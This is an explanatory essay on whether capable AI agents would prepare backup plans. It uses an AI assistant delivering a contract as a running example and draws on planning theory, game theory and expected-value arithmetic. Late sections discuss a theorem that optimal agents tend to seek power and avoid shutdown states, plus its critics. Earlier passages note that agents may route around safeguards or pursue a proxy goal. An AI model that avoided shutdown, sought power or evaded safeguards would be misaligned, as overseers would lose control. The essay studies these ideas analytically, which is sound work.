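# Would Advanced AI Systems Make Backup Plans, and What Would That Mean for Predicting Them?

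## The claim that a human-like machine would have a backup plan

A backup plan, or contingency plan, is a course of action chosen in advance to use if the first plan fails. People make such plans all the time, as when a driver picks a second road in case the first one is blocked. Some people who reason about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect a machine with human-like intelligence to do the same. They claim that it would recognize that its first plan might fail, prepare another without being told to, and therefore act in ways that surprise an observer who had looked only at the first plan.

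The claim that a human-like machine would have a backup plan combines three claims. The ability claim is that the machine can work out alternatives to its plan. The inclination claim is that it will do so unprompted. The prediction claim is that anyone who considers only the machine's first plan will misjudge what it does. All three tend to be true of a good human assistant, which is probably why people don't distinguish them.

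Versions of the idea are older than today's AI systems. In *Planning for Contingencies*, a 1990s paper on planning software, Pryor and Collins wrote that an autonomous agent in a complex setting "must be able to make and execute contingency plans". Their reason was that the standard planning programs of the time assumed full knowledge of the starting conditions, a predictable result for every action, and a world that changed only through the program's own actions. Someone who plans this way leaves the umbrella at home because the forecast is sunny, and has none when it rains. Pryor and Collins were describing what an agent needs to be able to do to avoid serious mistakes, not predicting that a capable agent will do it.

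*Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) described the deliberate search for ways the future might go wrong as a uniquely human ability that AI systems had yet to acquire. The paper predates language models that can carry out long tasks on their own, so this remark is evidence about the history of the idea, not about present machines.

### An assistant, a contract and a courier

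Suppose that at 1 p.m. an office manager tells an AI assistant to get a signed contract to a client by 5 p.m. The contract is in an envelope at the front desk. The assistant can search the web, read and send email, message the staff and book deliveries. It books a courier for 3 p.m., who will probably come but might not.

The assistant could now just wait. It could also ask the client whether a scanned copy would do, look up which other firms collect after three, or find out whether anyone in the office is driving that way. A careful human assistant would probably do at least one of these things. Whether the machine would do the same depends partly on what sort of machine it is.

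Its central part is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers make such models by deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains for non-specialists. The model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, the model predicts how pieces of human writing continue, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to improve the next one. Once the model has trained on a vast amount of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and do useful work.

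In ordinary delivery software, a programmer can look for the line of code that deals with a missing courier. A language model has no such line because its behaviour depends on weights set by training, not on rules written by hand. People mostly find out whether it prepares for a missing courier by watching what it does.

A model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, developers give it tools and let it take many steps. A tool is another program that the model can call by writing a request in a set form, such as an order to book a courier or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next request. In the office, the agent might look up the client's address, book the courier, read the confirmation, and check at three whether the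 driver has arrived. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names the power to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models. For example, an agent with a telephone tool can ring a second firm instead of only writing that someone should.

Many current models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act. In the office example, the assistant might write that the courier could be late and that a scan would work instead. An observer who can read this sees the alternative before the assistant acts on it. The observer learns less if no alternative is mentioned, because the model may produce one only when it needs it, and the written reasoning may not contain everything that shapes the next step.

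### What it means to say that the assistant has a goal

The manager wants the contract delivered and will be annoyed if it is not. Saying that the assistant has the goal of delivering it means much less than that.

One old test relies only on behaviour. In *The Principles of Psychology*, whose preface is dated 1890, James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo. A magnet draws the filings straight towards it, and if someone covers its poles with a card, the filings press against the card for ever. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it or finds another route. The filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what lies along it, whereas Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed destination.

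The online essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* applies much the same test to AI. Under its definition, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. This definition implies nothing about the system's feelings or internal workings. By this standard, the assistant has the goal of delivering the contract if it tries email when the courier fails, and something else when the email bounces.

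Both tests concern what happens after an obstacle appears. Romeo looks for a way over the wall when he reaches it, but he doesn't need to have planned ahead by bringing a ladder. A machine can therefore have a goal in this sense without having a backup plan.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a more demanding notion called "agentic planning," in which a system uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. Carlsmith's central example is a person who plans a trip and then takes it. A machine qualifies if it is similar enough to this person that we can predict its behavior in the same way. Its objectives need not be simple, lasting, or written down anywhere inside it, and it may have them only once someone has given it a task. This fits the assistant, which gets its goal from the manager's instruction and may no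 longer have it by evening.

The traveller in Carlsmith's example buys a flight to New York, double-checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. These are sensible precautions, but the traveller does not book a second flight. So even agentic planning does not by definition include a backup plan. Concluding that an agentic planner would have one requires a further premise, for instance that the planner's model of the world represents the chance of a cancelled flight and that the planner prepares for it in advance.

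An observer who mistakes the assistant's goal will look for the wrong alternatives. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks* warns that the target a system pursues may not be the one its developers trained it towards or its user asked for. If the assistant's goal is for the client to hold a signed contract by five, a second courier is an alternative, and perhaps a scan is too. If its goal is a task list with every item ticked, ticking the item at 4:59 would do just as well, even with the envelope still at the front desk.

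### How ability, inclination and prediction come apart

An assistant could be able to make backup plans without being inclined to make them. For example, the assistant might give five sound suggestions when a manager asks what the office could do if the courier failed to come, but simply book the courier and wait on a day when she doesn't ask.

Pryor and Collins built a program called Cassandra that makes backup plans. Given a description of what might turn out one way or another, it constructs a plan with a branch for each outcome that affects its goal and includes steps for finding out which outcome has occurred. If an office delivery depended on a courier, Cassandra would plan for both his arrival and his absence, with a check at three o'clock to decide between the two plans. But Pryor and Collins say that Cassandra does not decide when to plan or what to plan for, and they left aside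 whether a given outcome is worth planning for. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for language models. A model that writes an excellent business plan because the prompt asked for one does not count as an agentic planner on that ground, since it may not be producing the plan to advance any objective.

Designers can also build this inclination into a machine. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer proposed adding a stage after ordinary planning in which a program searches its plan for weak points, identifies events that could disrupt it there, and adds actions to limit the damage. In their example, an agent that has to cross a windy grid with sandpits buys and packs a grappling hook before setting out. The user does not have to mention the sandpits, because the program looks for such risks by default.

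If an assistant prepares nothing, we can't tell from that alone whether it lacked the ability or the inclination. Researchers who try to measure goals face a similar problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail consistently because its capabilities are limited, not because it lacks the goal, so the researchers first gave their agent standard capability tests. In the courier example, we could similarly ask the assistant directly what it would do and see whether its suggestions are any good.

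Some people think the gap between ability and inclination must close as machines improve. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks* makes a strong version of this argument: long real-world tasks involve repeated surprises, so a system that reliably completes them must keep returning to its target. The paper describes this connection as almost tautological, but a person could complete a long task by asking a model for a way around each setback, and the persistence would then be the person's. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the machine would recover from setbacks, not that it would need to prepare for them.

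Suppose the assistant does prepare a backup. At one o'clock, without being asked, it gets the client to agree to accept a scan if the paper contract has not arrived by half past four. The inclination claim is then true, but the prediction claim may still be false. If the courier comes at three, the assistant never sends the scan, and an observer who knew only about the courier will have predicted the delivery correctly. Even if the courier fails, an observer who predicted only that the client would have the contract by five will be right, though for the wrong reason. How much a backup plan undermines a forecast depends on how often the first plan fails and on what the observer is forecasting.

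The prediction claim can also be true of a machine that cannot work out alternatives. Email software often has access to a list of receiving servers for an address, and if one server does not respond, it tries the next. An observer who knew about only one server would wrongly expect a message to fail when that server went down. An engineer had put the second server on the list, perhaps years earlier, and the software only followed the list. Getting past an obstacle unexpectedly therefore does not show that a machine can plan.

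The word "human-like" can push a forecast in either direction. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes two opposite mistakes. Anthropomorphism is crediting a machine with human traits, such as vengefulness or a sense of fairness, that high intelligence does not require. Mechanomorphism is assuming that a "mere machine" must act blindly, like a runaway lawn mower. Someone risks the first mistake by expecting the assistant to have a second courier in mind because a conscientious person would, and the second by expecting it to stop at three o'clock because it was only following an instruction.

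People are an inconsistent standard because they don't always follow through on their plans. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then does not go. An assistant that thought of using a second courier firm but never looked up its number would also be human-like.

The difference between ability and inclination matters to AI risk assessors. The European Union's Code of Practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) looks for evidence of that risk in both the capabilities and the propensities of AI systems. The prediction claim matters to assessors because anyone who trusts a safeguard that blocks an agent's most obvious route is assuming that the agent doesn't have another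 route and won't find one.

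## What counts as a contingency plan

Some agents already have a backup plan, while others will find one only when they need it. Both kinds can behave identically until the first plan fails, and sometimes afterwards too. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that work out what to do, have exact terms for this difference.

### From a list of steps to a tree

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard definition of a planning problem, which has five parts, ⟨S, A, T, s₀, g⟩. S is the set of possible world states, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. T is a transition function, which gives the state that results from taking a given action in a given state. The agent starts in state s₀ and tries to reach a state that satisfies the goal condition g. A plan is a sequence of actions [a₀,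 …, aₘ] that leads from s₀ to such a state.

In the contract example, a state records where the envelope is, whether a courier is on order and what the client has received. The plan is [book the courier, hand over the envelope]. This definition doesn't allow for a backup plan because T gives exactly one result for each action, which here means that a booked courier always comes.

*Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes a common way to add uncertainty. A set of possible starting states replaces s₀, and an action may have several possible results. The agent's belief is the set of states that might be the real one. A sensor model specifies what the agent observes after acting, and each observation can rule out some states. At one o'clock, the assistant's belief includes a state in which the driver will come and one in which he won't, and checking the front desk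 at 3:15 rules out one of them.

An agent that can observe things can also have a plan with branches. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) defines a contingent plan as a tree with actions at its nodes and observations along its edges. The tree solves the problem if following it leads to the goal from every possible starting state. Suppose the client wants the paper contract but has agreed to take a scan if no driver turns up. The assistant's plan could be:

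1. Book a courier for 3:00.
2. At 3:15, check whether the envelope is still at the front desk.
3. (a) If it has gone, do nothing more.
   (b) If it is still there, scan the contract and email it to the client.

Step 2 does nothing to get the contract to the client, but without it the assistant could not tell which branch to follow. A program that considers only fixed sequences will assign no value to such a step. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two doors, each ten steps from the agent, one of which is locked at random. An agent that picks the wrong door has to walk eight more steps to the other, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. A switch two steps out of the way shows which door is locked, and an agent that checks it first always takes 12 steps. In a fixed sequence,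 visiting the switch wastes two steps, because the choice of door cannot depend on what the switch shows.

Branch 3(a) of the contract plan is empty. In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock gives a similar everyday example, in which he may plan to open his umbrella if it rains and have no special plan for dry weather. A plan B usually looks like this. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) sorts plans by the number and arrangement of their branch points. One type is a main line of actions with simple branches that don't branch again. The contract plan is of this type, with a single branch point.

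A plan tree grows quickly as it covers more possibilities. If every path through the tree has ten branch points with two outcomes each, the whole tree has 1,023 branch points. This is why a plan for every possible observation can be too large to use in practice, as *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* notes.

### Other ways of coping with failure

Suppose the assistant books the courier and gives no thought to anything else. At 3:15 it sees the envelope on the desk, works out that a scan would do, and emails one. The client receives the scan at the same time as she would have under the branching plan, but this is replanning, because at five past one the assistant had no plan to send it.

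Huang and colleagues studied language models that work in this way. In one of their test environments, the agent has to fetch a coin from a named room without knowing how the rooms connect. An agent they call aggressive assumes the missing connections, plans the whole route and replans only when a move fails. A conservative agent plans only as far as it has seen, for instance into the next unexplored room, and then replans. Neither agent works out in advance what to do if a door turns out not to exist.

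Some plans make a backup unnecessary. If the client would accept a scan as readily as paper, the assistant can email one and won't need a courier. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that is certain to reach the goal, whichever possible state the agent starts in and however its uncertain actions turn out. The agent doesn't need to observe anything along the way.

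Many problems have no conformant plan. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) describes a robot that has to make sure a window is locked at night. The robot knows that the window is not open, but not whether it is locked or merely closed. Flipping the lock locks a closed window but unlocks a locked one, so the robot has to check the window before deciding whether to flip the lock.

Booking two couriers for three o'clock is insurance. Each driver sets out whatever happens to the other, so the plan has no branches. It isn't conformant either, since both could get stuck in the same traffic. The assistant could turn it into a contingency plan by booking the second courier for four and cancelling that booking if the first one comes. Someone who saw only the two bookings might not be able to tell whether the assistant planned to cancel one if the other came.

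An agent can also keep its options open without any particular plan. The assistant booked the courier for three although the deadline was five, which leaves two hours for something else, but it may not have decided what. Spare time, spare money and a colleague with a car would help with many failures. Securing them in advance is preparation, but it isn't a contingency plan until the agent has decided how it would use them. A resolution to think again if the envelope is still there at 3:15 isn't a contingency plan either, because it has a condition but no course of action.

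### Why a policy has an answer to every failure

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. Imagine a program that guides couriers to a client's office by putting an arrow at every crossing in town. It works outwards from the office, and at each crossing it picks the street with the shortest remaining drive. A courier who takes a wrong turn will still arrive, because the next crossing has an arrow too. The program put an arrow there only because it puts one at every crossing, although it may look as if someone had prepared a route for that mistake.

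Planning programs compute policies in much the same way. Pollock explains that the standard method finds the best final action for every state, then the best action with two steps to go, and so on back to the first step.

A policy may prescribe a poor response to a failure. It covers every situation the program's map can represent, but if the map can't represent street closures, the arrows could repeatedly send the courier back to the same roadworks barrier.

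Game theorists use a similar idea. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook, defines a strategy as "a complete contingent plan". Formally, a strategy for player i is a function sᵢ that assigns to every unfinished history of play, h, an action from Aᵢ(h), the set of actions open to the player at that point. The function covers even histories that the strategy rules out.

In one of the textbook's examples, a referee puts a dollar on the table. Player 1 can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If he leaves it, the referee adds another dollar and player 2 has the same choice, and so on up to four dollars. A strategy for player 1 has to specify what he does at one dollar and at three, even though there will never be three if he takes the first. So "take the first, and take the three" and "take the first, but leave the three" count as different strategies, although they produce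 the same result against any opponent.

A player can therefore have a complete contingent plan, in this technical sense, without having prepared for anything. In the textbook, a strategy can be read as either the player's own plan or a full description of how he would behave. The two are the same for a player who always carries out his plan. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional reading of "strategy" does not fit how game theorists use the term.

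### Why people's plans have gaps

People rarely plan so completely. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan leads him to buy an airline ticket, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. He thinks human plans are typically partial like this because people have limited mental resources for working out details in advance and often lack information that they will have later.

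The traveller trusts himself to choose something in time if the train is late. He has not already chosen a taxi for that case, so a gap of this kind is not a branch.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for artificial agents. A major role of a plan in this design is to limit how much more reasoning the agent has to do. Once the agent has decided to go to a meeting, it works out how to get there and by default ignores options that would stop it from going. One component holds the conditions under which the agent should reconsider, and it will normally deliberate again if it comes to believe that its plan can no longer work. So the design provides for replanning, but it does not require the agent to have settled on an alternative beforehand. In this account, having a plan is partly a way to avoid thinking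 about alternatives, which gives little support to the expectation that a human-like machine would have a second plan ready.

The gaps would be pointless for an agent without such limits, because it could settle every detail without effort. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argued that for an ideal agent, with unlimited memory and computing power, a plan in Bratman's sense is the same as a game theorist's strategy. For agents with limited resources, Roy argued, plans have the further use of reducing a complicated decision to a manageable size.

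A puzzle from Pollock shows how far a real machine can be from the ideal. There are 300 blocks on a table and 300 buttons, and each button sends a robot arm to pick up one block. Pushing a button costs $2, and each block removed from the table earns $100. Each block is equally likely to be clean or greasy. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but has only a one-in-ten chance with a greasy one. The player has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks are left. Pollock reports that everyone he tried it on immediately found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look.

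A good planner will sometimes leave out a backup that it could easily have included. The obvious backup here is to check whether a block is still on the table after its button is pushed and, if it is, push the button again. That would be the best policy with only one block, but it is a mistake with 300. The first push for a block earns $53 on average after costs, while a second push after a failed first one earns only $8, so a second push is never worth one of the 300 turns.

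Programs that compute policies state by state cannot get even this far. Each block can be on or off the table and greasy or clean, which gives 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸⁰. Because the player can't see the grease, the program has to work with states of knowledge, and there are more than 10⁷⁴³ of them. Pollock concluded that existing methods of this kind could not solve the problem, though he left open that some refinement might. He suggested that people probably work out what to do about a single unspecified block, and that planning programs should likewise build a crude plan from simple parts and then improve it.

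The newest methods he considered date from 2001, and his evidence about people is informal. His argument is also stronger against listing a policy state by state than against having one. "Push a button you haven't pushed yet, and stop when there are none left" is a policy anyone can remember. A neural network can also hold a rule that covers an enormous number of situations without listing them.

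### From designed planners to trained networks

Engineers who want a machine to have backup plans have to decide how many it should make. "If you generated plans for all possible contingencies, you'd go nuts," Brian Williams of MIT told MIT News in *Automatic contingency planning*. In 2016, Williams, Pedro Santana of MIT and Sylvie Thiébaux of the Australian National University presented a planning algorithm that produces contingency plans and the conditions, such as a delay or a sensor reading, that should trigger a switch to each one.

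Their solution was to have the user say how much risk is acceptable. Someone planning a mission for an underwater robot might accept a 90% chance that it takes all its readings but want a 99.9% chance that it doesn't hit a rock face at speed. The algorithm treats these limits as a budget and drops any branch that would exceed it. To do this quickly, it uses estimates that may understate a branch's risk but never overstate it, so it never drops a branch that was within budget. Similarly, if a drive would take too long even in a straight line at top speed, there is no need to check the actual roads.

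*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a contingency planner for driving. One test case was a left turn across the path of an oncoming car that might or might not give way. The best fixed sequence of moves is to wait outside the intersection until the other car has passed. With a contingent plan, the car can do better by edging into the intersection, then turning if the other driver yields and waiting if not. Edging forward also signals the car's intention, so the other driver can respond to it.

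They tested this planner and several others in a driving simulator, on left turns, right turns and overtaking. In 82 of 90 runs, the contingency planner finished as quickly as an expert would have, without a near-collision. A cautious planner with a fixed sequence always finished but never matched the expert's speed. A planner that assumed the other driver would cooperate met the expert standard in only 30 runs, and had a near-collision whenever the other driver did not yield. The researchers chose situations in which contingency planning matters, so the results show how much it can help in those situations, but not how often drivers need it.

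Rhinehart and colleagues also trained a network on the left turn by trial and error, with rewards for good driving. The network did not build a tree of possible futures. After many collisions during training, the version that controlled only the car's acceleration learned to complete the turn every time without crashing. They point out that a policy learned this way can contain contingent plans implicitly. Anyone watching the two cars make the turn would have trouble telling which one had worked out its alternatives beforehand.

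A language model is also a policy. Its weights don't change during the task, so they already determine how likely each possible reply is to any text it might read, including a message that the driver never came. In that sense, its response to that message exists at one o'clock, just as the arrow exists at a crossing that no courier has reached. But this is true of every language model, including very bad ones, so people must mean something more when they predict that a capable machine will have a backup plan.

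A language model, unlike the arrows, can also write a plan. If the assistant writes out the branching plan at 1:05, it can read that plan at 3:15, which can affect what it does then. It may also weigh alternatives without writing them down. So a trained network is a policy by construction, and it may also be a planner.

### How to tell whether a system has a contingency plan

The assistant has a contingency plan if, before anything goes wrong, it has chosen an alternative and a condition for using it, and those choices then guide its behaviour. Its behaviour after a failure cannot establish that it had such a plan. It might send the scan at 3:16 because it had planned to, because it replanned quickly, or because its training makes it respond that way to a missing courier.

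The most useful evidence therefore comes from before the failure. At five past one, an observer could look for a written intention to send a scan if the envelope is still there at 3:15. An action that makes sense only as preparation for sending a scan, such as asking the client whether she would accept one, is also good evidence. Neither is conclusive alone. For example, the assistant might write down the intention out of habit and ignore it two hours later.

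An observer who can repeat the afternoon can check whether the plan has any effect. If the driver comes in some runs and not in others, the assistant should send the scan only when he doesn't come. The observer could also delete the written plan at two o'clock and see whether the assistant responds differently to a missing driver. Or the observer could have the client write at two that she can't accept a scan after all. An assistant that was relying on the scan should then start looking for another backup, even though nothing has yet gone wrong with the courier.

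Some machines meet only part of this standard. The planner that Chowdhury and colleagues built gives each plan an alternative ending that the agent could change to after making an observation, and it rates the plan higher if having that option would save time. It then carries out only the first two stages of the best plan and plans again based on what it sees. The alternative can affect the agent's first move, for instance by sending it to check the switch before choosing a door, but the agent doesn't keep the alternative for later. An observer who searched its memory would find no backup plan and might wrongly conclude that it had never considered what could go wrong.

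## When preparing a backup in advance is worth it

Someone who expects a capable agent to prepare backups can argue for it from four premises:

1. The agent's goal outlasts any one plan for reaching it.
2. The agent recognizes that its plan may fail.
3. The agent can find an alternative.
4. Preparing the alternative early, instead of improvising after a failure, helps by more than it costs.

If all four are true, an agent that does whatever best serves its goal will prepare a backup.

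After a plan fails, an agent still has a goal to pursue only if the goal was something other than carrying out that plan. If the manager wants the client to have the contract by five, the assistant still needs to get it there when no driver appears, but if she asked only for a courier at three, it finished the job when it made the booking. An agent may also give up because the goal isn't worth paying for a second courier.

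To recognize that its plan may fail, the assistant has to know that drivers sometimes don't turn up and see that this could happen with its own booking. It also has to judge how likely that is, usually without seeing the firm's vans or schedule.

There may also be no alternative. If the client insists on the paper original and only one firm serves her town, the assistant has no backup to prepare, even if it can identify exactly what might go wrong.

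The fourth premise is about amounts, so we can test it with some arithmetic.

### What a backup is worth

Let p be the chance that the first plan fails and V the value of reaching the goal. If the agent improvises after a failure, its alternative succeeds with probability q₀. If it has prepared, the alternative succeeds with probability q₁. Preparing costs c, in the same units as V, and the agent pays this whether or not the first plan fails. On average, it can then expect:

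- without preparation: (1 − p)V + pq₀V
- with preparation: (1 − p)V + pq₁V − c

The first term is the same in both lines, so preparing is worth it when

p(q₁ − q₀)V > c.

Suppose the courier has a 20% chance of not coming and delivery is worth 100, so p = 0.2 and V = 100. If the client has already agreed to accept a scan, the scan succeeds 90% of the time. If the assistant waits until 3:15 to ask her, she sees the message in time only half the time. Asking early therefore gains 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) × 100 = 8. If bothering her counts as a loss of 2, the assistant should ask early.

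If she answers messages quickly, so that asking at 3:15 would work 85% of the time, the gain falls to 1 and the assistant should leave her alone. If instead she boards a plane at three and can't reply, q₀ is 0 and the gain rises to 18.

Preparation is never worth more than pV, which is 20 in this example. A backup for the backup is worth much less, because it matters only if both the courier and the scan fail, which happens 2% of the time. Even if it raised the chance of success in that case from 0 to 90%, it would be worth only 1.8. A sensible agent will therefore often prepare only one backup.

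The calculation uses the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. An assistant that puts the chance of a missing courier at 2% instead of 20% will value the early message at 0.8 instead of 8 and won't send it. Its overconfidence in couriers might lead an observer to conclude, wrongly, that it isn't inclined to prepare.

The chance that the backup works once the first plan has failed, q₁, is also easy to overestimate, because it may be much lower than the backup's usual chance of working. For example, a flood that stops the first courier may also stop a second courier who nearly always comes.

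Finally, the formula assumes that preparing a backup doesn't change p. It could change p if the backup used money or attention that the first plan needed, or if having a backup reduced the effort put into the first plan, as may happen with people.

### Why a good improviser has less reason to prepare

A more capable agent won't necessarily make more backup plans, because ability raises q₀ as well as q₁. A very capable assistant that found no driver at 3:15 might immediately think of a scan, find the client's other email address and ring her office at the same time. The better it is at improvising like this, the less it gains from preparing at one o'clock.

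Ability can also reduce c. If a fast model can list five alternatives at a c of 0.1, even a gain of 1 justifies listing them. But ability doesn't make couriers cheaper or the client more patient, so a fast and capable agent might think of many alternatives but prepare few of them.

Improvising doesn't help when the failure removes the alternatives, or when they run out while the agent is waiting. If the last van of the day leaves at three, an assistant that starts looking for one at 3:15 will not get it, however quickly it thinks. A skydiver who is good at solving problems still needs to pack a reserve parachute before jumping. To predict whether an agent will prepare, we need to know what will still be possible after a failure, as well as how capable the agent is.

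### An experiment with changing routes

*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated agents that have to find food on a grid every day. Each agent sees only the cells next to it, and some barriers move overnight.

One agent remembers where it saw barriers and food, uses these memories to plan a route, and replans if it meets an unexpected barrier. Another repeats the route it took the day before. A third can smell which moves would bring it closer to the food. When their main method fails, all three switch to exploring the cells they have visited least.

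The researchers ran the agents on grids of 15 by 15 cells, with barriers in 30% of them. In the changing version, about a tenth of the barriers moved each night and the agents' moves sometimes went wrong. The average numbers of steps to the food were:

| Agent | Changing grid | No changes or faulty moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from memory | 80 | 18 |
| Follows smell | 99 | 70 |
| Repeats yesterday's route | 209 | 39 |

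A ready-made route worked better than a sense of smell when the grid stayed the same, but much worse when the grid changed. The planner did best in both cases. It had prepared by storing a map rather than a backup route, which made it better at improvising a new route when it needed one.

Another test comes closer to a backup plan. Madani and colleagues put the food in one of two corners, chosen at random each day. A planner that remembered only the previous day needed 124 steps on average, because it had to search whenever the food had moved. With five days of memory, it usually knew of a second place to look and needed 59 steps. With ten days, it still needed 55.

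The planner's advantage over a simpler agent, which followed smell and wandered at random when blocked, depended on how reliable the planner's memories were. When moves never went wrong, the advantage grew to more than thirtyfold on harder grids. As faulty moves became more common, the planner lost track of where it was more often, and eventually the simpler agent did better.

These results show the benefits of remembering and planning, but not whether those benefits justify the extra computation, because the researchers counted only the agents' steps. They also chose each agent's fallback method themselves, so no agent had to decide whether having one was worth it.

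### Keeping options open

An agent can also prepare by delaying an action that it can't undo. Suppose the client is equally likely to be at her office or at home, and at two o'clock her calendar will show which. There is only one signed original, and the assistant can't call a driver back once he has left. If it sends him at one, he has a 50% chance of going to the right place. If it waits until two, it will know where to send him, and he will still have a 90% chance of arriving in time. With V = 100, sending him at one is worth 50 and waiting is worth 90.

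The difference of 40 is the option value of keeping the envelope for another hour. That value exists only if the assistant learns something useful by waiting and can't undo its first choice. If the calendar never showed where the client was, waiting would only waste an hour, and if the assistant could redirect the driver by phone, it might as well send him at one o'clock.

Economists developed this idea in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people overvalue irreversible projects, such as building on wild land, when they ignore what they might learn by waiting. David Kreps later studied people who prefer a longer menu because they don't yet know what they will want to eat.

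*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a general version for agents that maximize expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one situation gives such an agent every option it would have in another, plus an extra one, the first situation can't be worth less to it, because it can ignore the extra option. If the extra option might serve its goal better, the agent may give something up or take a risk to get it. Free information can't hurt such an agent either, since the agent can act as it would have without the information.

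But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that we can't always tell which of two situations gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

His proof uses a choice that we can illustrate with four possible outcomes. The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, or it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with any other should rule out the one it dreads, because it then gets an acceptable outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else should raise that outcome's probability, because its chance of success is then 1/2 instead of 1/3.

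The same is true of backups, since each kind is better for some goals than for others. If the manager's only fear is that the contract will get lost, the assistant might make a certified copy. If she cares only about the five o'clock deadline, it might find a second courier.

### A theorem about optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a result about agents that keep their options open. It modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each, set by a reward function that represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

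For example, an agent might reach a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, it has to stay in state A forever. If it turns right, it can settle permanently in either B or C. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The best state is on the right in four of the six possible orders, so most of these reward functions make it optimal to turn right.

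The proof swaps the rewards of A and B whenever A is best, which produces a reward function for which turning right is best. Every reward function that makes turning left best is therefore paired with one that makes turning right best, and the reward functions that make C best remain unpaired.

More generally, let F(a) be the set of ways the agent could distribute its time among the states if it takes action a now. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of F(a′) into a member of F(a), and that the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them now. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour a over a′ as favour a′ over a. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. A related result in the paper implies that, for most reward functions, an agent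 maximising long-run average reward does best to avoid such a state.

The theorem applies only to optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also point out that seeking power can be a detour. Power here is roughly the average reward that an optimal agent could get from a state, taken over many possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which moving north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 and north-east with a probability of 2/3.

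A more important limit for backup plans is that the theorem is based on counting goals rather than failures. At the fork, the agent knows what it wants and its moves always work. If C is best, it turns right, settles in C, and never needs B. Turning right is more likely only to an observer who doesn't know which state the agent prefers. The theorem also covers worlds with chance events, where a second option could serve as a backup. But we can't work out from a count of reward functions how often a particular agent's plan will fail or whether a backup would be worth preparing.

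### What the theorem's critics object to

The theorem supports the broader idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for almost any goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an assistant may not wake the client even if it knows that doing so would improve its chances of delivering the contract. In the formula for backups, concerns like this belong in c.

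Thorstad also argues that we learn little about what an actual agent will do by counting rearranged goals. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these values would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Likewise, developers don't choose an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but reply that it may be hard to find goals that don't reward bad forms of power-seeking.

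His Dreamland example challenges the counting of states itself. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

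The value of having several backups depends on how differently they could turn out, which a count does not show. Three courier firms, for example, amount to only one option if they all send their parcels in the same van.

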